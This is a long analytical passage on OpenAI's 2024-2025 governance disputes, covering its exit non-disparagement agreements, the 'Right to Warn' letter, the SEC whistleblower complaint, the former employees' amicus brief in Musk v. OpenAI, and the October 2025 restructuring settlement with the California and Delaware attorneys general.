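Altman approved the terms by signing the documents, but he may not have read or remembered them, since chief executives sign long legal documents on their lawyers' advice. He may also have had no part in the emails to departing staff. Still, he had agreed to a power that he later said should never have existed. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statements contradicted the documents.

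Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that he was responsible for the delay. But he had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the threat. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In his first apology, Altman had invited worried former employees to contact him. OpenAI then went further, removing non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and beginning to write to former employees. Its message, which appears in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), promised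 not to cancel vested units whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo therefore presumably kept the equity he had been prepared to lose.

The release had an exception for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Such terms are more likely in individually negotiated exits, so the exception may have covered some senior people, though OpenAI did not say how many. The online post *OpenAI Fallout* suggested that some prominent safety researchers might not have received the message. This was speculative but difficult to refute, because anyone still under an agreement could not have said so.

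OpenAI also did not promise that it would never bar critics from tender offers. When Vox asked, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Kwon apologised for the distress the terms had caused.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler and two who stayed anonymous. Four were current OpenAI employees, all anonymous. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic.

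They argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than governments do, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, since these mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the dangers were not yet subject to any law. The signatories asked companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and stop using vested pay to retaliate against critics;
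- give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last demand is the most contentious, because a company could reasonably worry that an employee who misjudged a risk would publish something useful to a competitor or a criminal. The signatories tried to address this concern by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI's board had announced an anonymous hotline in March, but the signatories wanted a channel that also reached regulators and outside experts.

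The letter does not mention the Charter. The signatories wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives. OpenAI had told the Senate it had a structure of this kind. The signatories wanted protection for individual employees instead. In a statement reported by TIME, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but she did not accept the letter's demands.

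### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024, some insiders also filed a complaint about the contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investments such as company shares and had the power to punish OpenAI. The SEC rewards people who report violations, and its rules restrict agreements that discourage such reports. The complainants had to show only that OpenAI's contracts broke those rules, not that the company had betrayed its mission.

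The complaint became public on July 13 through The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). The law firm representing the whistleblowers listed four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
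- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves contained securities violations.
- They had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell current and former staff about their rights. The allegations came from one side's lawyers, but the SEC could check them by reading the contracts. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. If those terms had been unlawful while in force, removing them would not undo the violation.

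Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against such agreements for years, wrote to Altman asking for the revised contracts, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations (Grassley, 2024). The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

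Grassley's letter also raised a complaint about product testing. The Washington Post had reported, a day before its story on the contracts, that OpenAI rushed its tests of the model GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. Employees said the company had "failed" to follow its own testing protocol, which was meant to prevent catastrophic misuse such as help with building biological weapons. Meyer, in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024), wrote that staff had nine days for the safety tests. Held denied that OpenAI had cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Whether nine days was too few depends on what the testers had planned and what they left out.

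### Quieter departures

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Kokotajlo told Goldman that, by his estimate, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024. Those who had left included co-founder John Schulman and Todor Markov, who later submitted a declaration in Musk's lawsuit. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI repeated that it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

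This was one critic's count, and Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had left. Schulman moved to Anthropic, and some members of the Superalignment team continued similar work elsewhere in OpenAI. The company created a safety and security committee in May, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI security, to its board. Other prominent AI researchers, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought concern about AGI was overblown. In their view, having fewer people work on AGI risk would not make ChatGPT less safe.

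Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left OpenAI in October after more than six years. His team had studied how OpenAI and the world should prepare for AGI, and OpenAI disbanded it when he left. Brundage said OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he worked outside the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

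Brundage was not trying to expose a betrayal. Altman had commented on drafts of his farewell post, and Brundage encouraged people to keep working at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He hesitated to accept them because they might compromise his independence. A spokesperson said the company was excited to follow his work.

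Rosie Campbell, who had worked on Brundage's team, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues in a farewell message that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she thought she could pursue the mission of safe and beneficial AGI more effectively from outside. Some of the past year's changes had unsettled her, as had the loss of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. Like Brundage, she still supported the company's stated goal.

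### Why so many people spoke

The exit agreements explain much of the timing. Hilton had been gone for more than a year when he disclosed his agreement on May 24, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing people from theirs. Eleven days later he signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name. The agreements also gave critics a cause with wide appeal inside the company, since employees could object to losing pay they had already earned without believing that AGI was close or dangerous. The letter's first demand targets these agreements, and the SEC complaint challenged them along with OpenAI's employment agreements.

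The exit agreements explain much less about why people wanted to criticise OpenAI. Leike and Kokotajlo did so before the company released anyone from the agreements' terms, and the four current employees who signed the letter were not yet subject to one. These people were worried about how OpenAI was preparing for AGI. The company had attracted many of them by promising to take that problem seriously, so it had hired and kept the people most likely to object if they thought it was neglecting its mission. The New Yorker reported that early programmers accepted large pay cuts to join what Altman said would remain a pure nonprofit. Leike told the magazine that the Superalignment effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

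The Charter's wording played a smaller part in 2024. Leike wrote that OpenAI was carrying a responsibility "on behalf of humanity", which resembles the Charter's duty to humanity, but his specific complaints were about priorities and compute. Kokotajlo did use the word "betrayal" when he spoke to Goldman about OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He said OpenAI had betrayed a 2022 plan in which AI companies would study the long-term risks, make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and let lawmakers use the results as a template.

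## The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI, April 2025

Former employees relied much more heavily on the Charter after OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business. On April 11, 2025, twelve of them asked a federal court for permission to file an amicus brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. They argued that OpenAI had recruited them by promising nonprofit control and would betray its mission by ending it. Less than three weeks later, the judge refused to accept the brief.

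### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI published the plan on December 27, 2024. Its for-profit arm would become a PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its interest in the existing company for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

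OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was that it needed more money. In 2019 it had guessed that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Five years later the largest technology companies were investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI said investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained, correctly, that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, but Altman had presented the same restriction to the Senate as a safeguard nineteen months earlier.

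The plan would make the nonprofit extremely rich, but it was hard to tell how much influence it would have because OpenAI did not say how many votes its shares would carry. Brundage raised this problem within a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He also worried that a well-funded nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company". For a charity whose purpose is to make AGI go well, decisions about how to test and price AI models probably matter more than grants to hospitals. Leike also objected, saying the plan was "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI."

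### What the investors had asked for

The Japanese investment group SoftBank led the 2025 funding round that gave OpenAI until the end of the year to restructure. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* that this deadline replaced the two-year deadline from the previous round.

Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the company would arrange $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December, with other investors supplying up to $10 billion of the total. If OpenAI missed the deadline, which could slip to early 2026 in some circumstances, SoftBank would cut its December commitment to $10 billion. Other investors could still add $10 billion, which explains why some news reports said the round would shrink to $30 billion and others said $20 billion. OpenAI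 therefore stood to lose between $10 billion and $20 billion.

SoftBank described its condition as a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its returns, and OpenAI's included the profit cap. On this wording, SoftBank was asking for a change in who got the money, not for the nonprofit to give up control. Singh's source described the condition more broadly, as a transition to a for-profit company, and investors may well have wanted both. But OpenAI argued that it had to end nonprofit control to raise capital, and the published terms of its largest round don't quite support that. It could perhaps have removed the cap and left the nonprofit in charge.

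### The twelve and their lawyers

The signatories had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Four of them had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in the governance division, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described him;
- Jacob Hilton, who had worked on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend;
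- William Saunders;
- Carroll Wainwright.

Rosie Campbell, from Brundage's old team, signed as Rosemary Campbell. Todor Markov, a former researcher, added his own declaration. The others were Steven Adler, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Jeffrey Wu. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that most of the group had worked in safety, alignment or policy.

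Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the brief. According to Gazetteer SF, he had earlier represented 15 former OpenAI employees who wanted to warn the public about the company. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, was local counsel, the lawyer who handles a filing in a court where the lead lawyer doesn't normally practise.

Musk was an awkward ally for people worried about a race to AGI, because he ran a competitor, xAI. OpenAI had countersued him that week, accusing him of using "bad-faith tactics" to slow it down. Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". Legally, though, the brief supported Musk, since the twelve were asking the judge not to dismiss his case.

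### The case for keeping control

The brief's central claim was that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role. The twelve former employees reasoned that it would lose its oversight of the business developing AGI, and they cited Altman's Senate testimony in support.

OpenAI's lawyers could reply that control is only a means to the mission, and that a charity's directors may change the means. The argument therefore depends on whether the nonprofit could do as much good with money as with control. One former employee, speaking anonymously to Obsolete, compared OpenAI to a charity that existed to make nuclear technology benefit humanity and held a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943. No sale price would leave that charity better able to pursue its purpose. Michael Dorff, who directs an institute on business law at UCLA,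 agreed that he could not see any amount of money that would leave OpenAI better able to pursue its own.

The best reply is that if OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete, the nonprofit would control a laboratory that no longer mattered, and AGI would come from a company that no charity controlled. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* gives the company's version of this argument, which adds that the nonprofit's stake would grow with the business and fund the nonprofit's work. But OpenAI had become the leader in its field under nonprofit control, with $13 billion from Microsoft. The board needed to show that this kind of financing had run out, but in its December post it mostly just asserted this.

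### What leaders told their staff

Unlike outside lawyers, the twelve could recall what OpenAI's leaders had said to them. They wrote that executives had repeatedly called the structure essential to the mission. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) cites one example, the brief's claim that Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's governance and oversight were "critical" to ensuring that safety and broad social benefits came ahead of short-term financial gains.

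They also said OpenAI had used the structure to recruit. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some people turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI honest. The twelve concluded that ending that oversight would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments.

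This fits what OpenAI told the public in 2019, that employees would sign agreements putting the Charter first. A recruit who asked about the structure could have read the same thing on OpenAI's website. The claim about the 2020 meeting relies on the memories of people who later turned against the company, but it's hard to see why Altman would have told his staff anything different from what he later told the Senate.

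### Whether a PBC could stop and assist

The twelve former employees argued that under the new plan, OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to the stop-and-assist clause. They expected that if a rival got close to AGI, shareholders would press OpenAI to catch up instead, even if that meant cutting corners on safety.

Suppose OpenAI is worth $300 billion, its valuation when the former employees filed their brief, and a careful rival is about to build AGI. If OpenAI stopped competing, its value might fall by half, which would cost shareholders $150 billion. A PBC's directors could lawfully accept that loss after weighing it against the public benefit, but shareholders elect those directors and could replace them with people who would keep racing. The rival would know this. When deciding whether to spend several more months on testing, it would be unwise to count on OpenAI standing aside,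 even if everyone on OpenAI's board sincerely meant to keep that promise.

Investors could not vote out the directors under nonprofit control, so the twelve were right that the plan would weaken the clause. But they probably overestimated how credible the clause had been before. In November 2023, the staff had forced the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman. Many employees owned equity, and they would have had more to lose if OpenAI abandoned its main project than if Altman left.

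The December post also suggested that the stop-and-assist clause was losing force. In it, OpenAI called its mission "a continuous objective" that went beyond building any one system. The clause assumes that AGI is a recognisable endpoint that one laboratory reaches first. If AGI arrives as a long series of products from several companies, managers could argue that it is never time to help a rival. OpenAI did not mention the Charter in the post, and as Not for Private Gain noted in April 2025, it had not publicly said whether the PBC would honour the clause.

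### Markov's declaration

Markov's three-page declaration was harsher than the brief. He wrote that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. He inferred that Altman was probably also lying about other important things, including OpenAI's commitment to the Charter. Markov had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" meant to "attract and retain idealistic talent while providing no real check" on the company's growth. The restructuring plan further convinced him that OpenAI had used the Charter all along to manipulate staff and the public.

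Altman's signature on the papers that let OpenAI cancel equity supports part of this, though it does not show what he remembered. Even a proven lie in 2024 would be weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended when they wrote the Charter in 2018, since they may have meant it then and found it inconvenient six years later. The declaration is good evidence that one insider lost trust in Altman, but much weaker evidence of a plan to deceive from the start.

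The declaration also seems to be in some tension with the brief, because if the Charter had never restrained OpenAI, it isn't obvious what the restructuring would destroy. But nonprofit control was a legal power to dismiss managers, including those who ignored the Charter's principles. Markov could consistently believe that OpenAI's leaders had ignored the principles and that the charity should keep this power. He told Obsolete that the "fundamental question" was whether the nonprofit would maintain legal control.

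He told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, which makes his criticism easier to believe. But he had gone to work as a researcher at Anthropic, a competitor that could gain if OpenAI's fundraising stalled.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI said that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. It said the for-profit arm would become a PBC, "the same structure as other AI labs like Anthropic" and Musk's xAI. It pointed out that some of the signatories now worked at Anthropic, but did not comment directly on what Markov had said about Altman.

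The reassurance about the nonprofit did not address the twelve former employees' complaint. They expected the nonprofit to survive with a great deal of money but no control over the business.

The comparison with rivals is stronger. It is a little strange to work at a PBC that builds frontier AI while telling a court that OpenAI must not become one. The signatories could answer that neither Anthropic nor xAI had developed under a charity's control, with the donations and tax benefits that came with charitable status. A company can break a promise by adopting a form that is acceptable for a competitor that never made it. Still, if a PBC is a tolerable place to build AGI, the harm to the world from OpenAI's plan may have been smaller than the brief suggested, even if the breach of trust was real.

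### Why the judge refused the brief

On May 1, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the twelve former employees permission to file their brief, in the order that decided which of Musk's claims could continue. She held that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

OpenAI and Microsoft had asked her to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a legal claim. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) explained, whether OpenAI had broken a contract or committed fraud was a question for later. The twelve former employees' offer to confirm the facts could not help much, because the judge was already assuming them.

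Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025) describes the issues the judge did have to decide. One was whether Musk's emails with the founders between 2015 and 2019 formed an express contract. She ruled that they did not, although he could still try to prove a contract implied by the parties' conduct. Another was whether he had waited too long to allege fraud. Nothing Altman told staff at a 2020 meeting would have settled either issue.

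Her ruling on false advertising matters even more for the employees' argument. She dismissed that claim partly because Musk had not shown that he relied on OpenAI's public statements. By his own account, he had agreed to provide money in June 2015, six months before the founding announcement, which he had helped to write. Because the claim depended on Musk's own reliance, what a researcher believed when she joined in 2019 could not substitute for it.

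In refusing the brief, the judge did not find that the twelve were wrong. Courts usually want facts to come from witnesses who testify under oath and can be cross-examined, and an amicus brief presents facts without either safeguard. Campbell later testified at the 2026 trial, where the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit. The twelve also got part of what they wanted on May 1, 2025, even though their brief had been refused. The judge dismissed many of Musk's claims but let his claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust go to trial, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*.

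### Why Encode's brief got in

The same judge had accepted an amicus brief from Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Encode (2024) filed it on December 29, two days after OpenAI published its plan, to support Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until trial. Microsoft opposed the brief, according to a list of court filings published by Law360.

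Encode had earlier made much the same case as the former employees. It argued that a PBC would have to balance the public benefit against investors' interests, whereas the nonprofit could put humanity first. It warned that the plan would undermine the stop-and-assist clause and the board's power to act in an emergency. It also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because AGI might transform society within a few years. Two well-known AI researchers publicly backed Encode. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize, said that letting OpenAI tear up its promises when they became inconvenient would send a very bad message to others in the field. Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley said the nonprofit would be "giving up its own reason for existing".

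Encode had the advantage of filing while the judge was still considering an injunction. Judges must ask whether an injunction would serve the public interest, so an argument about the consequences for society was relevant to her decision. When the former employees filed in April, she had already refused the injunction and no longer had to decide that question.

The briefs also differed in content. Encode had no inside knowledge and argued from public documents, while the employees described meetings and promises. Their first-hand experience made their brief newsworthy but also made it look like untested evidence. They might have done better filing in December, because judges consider evidence when ruling on an injunction, but their account still would not have been cross-examined.

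After Encode got into the case, OpenAI subpoenaed the group's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as part of the litigation with Musk. Among other things, OpenAI demanded documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*.

### What employees' reliance can prove

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property intending it to be used for a charitable purpose, and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Courts therefore look mainly at what the donor and the recipient said and did around the time of the gift. In March the judge had called it a toss-up whether Musk's donations met this test.

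Employees' reliance cannot create such a trust, because OpenAI paid for their labour with salaries and equity. A speech in 2020 also cannot change the terms of donations that OpenAI had already accepted.

Suppose an engineer turned down $700,000 a year at Google to earn $500,000 at OpenAI because she trusted the nonprofit. Over four years, she gave up $800,000 in pay. This is good evidence that she believed what OpenAI told her, and that OpenAI therefore got her work more cheaply. It is not evidence of what a donor was promised. She might have a claim of her own if someone made her a definite promise, but general talk about the importance of nonprofit control could easily be too vague. A court would also be more likely to award her money than to order OpenAI to keep its structure. She might not get even that, since her OpenAI equity might now be worth far more than the pay she gave up.

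The employees' evidence does help show how OpenAI understood its own purpose. The certificate of incorporation does not require the nonprofit to control whoever builds AGI. But if Altman told staff that this control was critical, and recruiters repeated it for years, then OpenAI seems to have regarded it as more than just one option among several. The board could still have changed its mind in good faith in 2024, but it would have more to explain, because it would be abandoning something its own chief executive had described as critical to putting safety first.

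The twelve former employees are also a small and unusual sample. They worked largely in safety and policy, where one would expect employees to care most about governance. Their account is strong evidence that OpenAI made these statements, but weaker evidence that the typical employee joined because of them. Almost all staff had been ready to move to Microsoft in 2023, though not all for the same reasons.

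The recruitment argument also bears on the founders' motives. Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA nonprofit specialist, told Obsolete that the founders' emails showed their choice of a nonprofit "really was driven by recruiting needs". That motive would not release the charity from its obligations, though it may cast doubt on the sincerity of OpenAI's charitable purpose. Trust law is mostly concerned with the terms on which people gave and accepted property, and much less with what the recipient privately hoped to gain. Private motive matters far more in a fraud claim, where the plaintiff has to show that the speaker did not mean the promise. Musk alleged that the founders had promised a nonprofit to get his money while planning to enrich themselves. Markov made a similar accusation about how OpenAI got its employees' labour, but neither he nor the other eleven former employees were suing.

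The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not need to prove that anyone had relied on OpenAI's promises. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation had already dedicated its assets to charity, regardless of what Musk's emails meant, and they could ask directly whether the nonprofit would serve that purpose by giving up control. They could also hear from former employees without applying a court's rules on amicus briefs. Fortune reported that less than two weeks after Lessig filed the brief, he and several of the twelve former employees signed an open letter to the two attorneys general.

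## The appeals to the attorneys general and the settlement of October 2025

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had powers that the former employees lacked. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, before OpenAI had published its restructuring plan. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to study the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

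### The open letter of April 2025

Ten former OpenAI employees signed Not for Private Gain. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was listed first. Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry had joined the amicus brief earlier that month. The others were Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several law professors also signed. Not for Private Gain relied on OpenAI's certificate and public statements and on case law, so the attorneys general could check most of the argument without depending on anyone's memory.

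They listed six safeguards that OpenAI had at the time, and what they expected to happen to each under the December 2024 plan:

- Profit came second to the charitable purpose. The plan would end this.
- OpenAI's leaders had a duty to the charitable purpose that the attorneys general could enforce. The plan would end this too.
- A cap limited investors' profits, and the nonprofit owned the excess. Press reports suggested that the cap would go.
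- OpenAI had committed to a board with an independent majority. It had not said whether the PBC would have one.
- AGI would belong to the nonprofit. Under the plan it would by default belong to the PBC.
- The Charter contained the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would honour it.

The signatories argued that no price could make up for the loss of control, and they pointed out that OpenAI did not even plan to spend the money on making AGI safe. The nonprofit could spend money on influencing how companies build AGI, but by 2025 it could not have bought as much influence as it already had. The nonprofit also appeared to receive nothing for its control under the plan. If its existing economic interest was worth $30 billion, it would receive $30 billion in PBC shares and still lose control.

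OpenAI had said it needed the new structure to compete. The signatories replied that competing helps the mission only if the world is better off when OpenAI, rather than a rival, builds AGI. They doubted this, and supported their charity-law argument with the 2024 complaints about the unkept compute pledge, the hurried safety tests and the exit agreements. In their view, nonprofit control was what set OpenAI apart from its rivals, and OpenAI was proposing to abandon it.

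However, all those failures happened while the nonprofit was in control. The signatories partly conceded this when they wrote that the safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove those safeguards. They asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision, and to make sure the board had its own staff, budget and flow of information.

### The reversal of May 5

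On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. Jennings's office attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI said its board had decided after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. The open letter may have helped, but the attorneys general probably had more influence because they could take OpenAI to court.

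Much of the plan survived, including the business's conversion to a PBC and the removal of the profit cap. SoftBank's finance chief said that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed". SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, would apparently accept control by a charity as long as the cap was removed, as the published terms of its investment had suggested.

The nonprofit's "control" also became narrower. Its board had managed the business itself, with a duty to put the mission first in every decision. Under the revised plan, it would choose the PBC's directors, who would run the business and balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Suppose OpenAI had to decide whether to lobby against a law that would protect the public but cost the company $2 billion a year. The old board could consider the $2 billion only so far as the money served the mission. The PBC's directors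 could weigh the loss to shareholders against the public benefit and lawfully decide to lobby, though the nonprofit could replace them if it disagreed.

### OpenAI's letter to California

A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had separately petitioned Bonta on April 9 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers answered on May 15 in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They promised that the nonprofit could remove PBC directors at any time and for any reason, and that the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for a sale or a change of mission.

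The lawyers' best points were decent answers to the charge that OpenAI had already broken the law. The nonprofit's main assets were its stakes in the capped-profit company, and the lawyers said nobody had diverted those stakes to private use. When the nonprofit transferred assets to that company in 2019, it received a stake that was fair according to an independent valuation. They added that charities often control businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation does with the company behind the Firefox browser. These points don't help much in judging the restructuring, because the nonprofit was about to give up its claim to profits above the cap, and the lawyers did not say what that claim was worth.

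OpenAI's complaint that the petition was inaccurate was much weaker. Its lawyers said it was untrue that "OpenAI proposes to eliminate any and all control" by the nonprofit over its core work. The petition's statement fairly described OpenAI's published plan as it stood on April 9, and OpenAI changed the plan almost four weeks later. The lawyers also quoted the twelve former employees' brief, which called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard", as evidence that the structure had served the mission well.

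The lawyers also attacked the critics' motives. They wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, many of whom stood "to massively profit if OpenAI falters", had sponsored a false story about it, and that the petition's legal positions echoed those of competitors. Musk ran a competitor, but the lawyers gave no evidence that the charities and labour leaders behind the petition would gain anything. They also said there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed Altman in 2023 for money. One former employee who had signed the staff letter angrily disputed this, because people had millions of dollars at stake in the share sale at the time.

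Bonta's office had by then refused to make Musk a relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue on the public's behalf. Bonta chose to keep his enforcement power rather than share it with a critic who could easily afford lawyers. OpenAI's letter mentions the refusal only in a footnote about tax.

### The OpenAI Files and the subpoenas

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, an online collection of documents and reporting on OpenAI's restructuring, leadership, safety practices and conflicts of interest. Most of the material was already public but scattered across court filings and news stories.

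The Not for Private Gain coalition later cited the section on directors' outside interests when it questioned the board's independence. Taylor, the chairman, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. OpenAI had described both to Bonta as independent directors. A director whose products depend on OpenAI's models has a reason to dislike delays in releasing them, although being a customer doesn't make someone loyal to OpenAI's shareholders, and a customer might even prefer OpenAI to earn less.

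Later in 2025 OpenAI used its litigation with Musk to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. They included Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose founder, Tyler Whitmer, had signed the open letter. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing them. That was a reasonable question for Encode, which had filed a brief on his side. Calvin said OpenAI also asked for Encode's private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law, which is harder to explain.

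Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and reminded the company that it had a duty to all of humanity. Former employees had used the Charter's language in a similar way, but Achiam still worked at OpenAI and was objecting to its treatment of outsiders.

### The terms of October 2025

Before the settlement, OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had clearly operated as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The attorneys general negotiated conditions instead. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California dated October 27, 2025. Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, issued a statement of no objection the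 next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The memorandum and the statement contain nearly the same commitments.

The Foundation holds Class N shares in the PBC, which give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that can vote on directors. But the California Attorney General left it to the Foundation's board to decide whether to give up the Class N shares. The Foundation could therefore end its own control of the PBC, although its directors would have to justify this as serving the mission.

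The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the PBC to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive. Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who was not on the PBC's board.

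Neither official publicly defined the safety and security questions on which PBC directors may consider only the mission. A decision about releasing a model that could help hackers surely counts, a Pentagon contract might, and a lobbying campaign probably doesn't. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's detailed powers, but OpenAI has not published it.

OpenAI must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new PBC mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state. He can hire experts to review the proposed change, and the Foundation pays their reasonable costs. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. These terms don't give him a veto, so he would have to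 go to court to block a merger, and he might have only three weeks to prepare.

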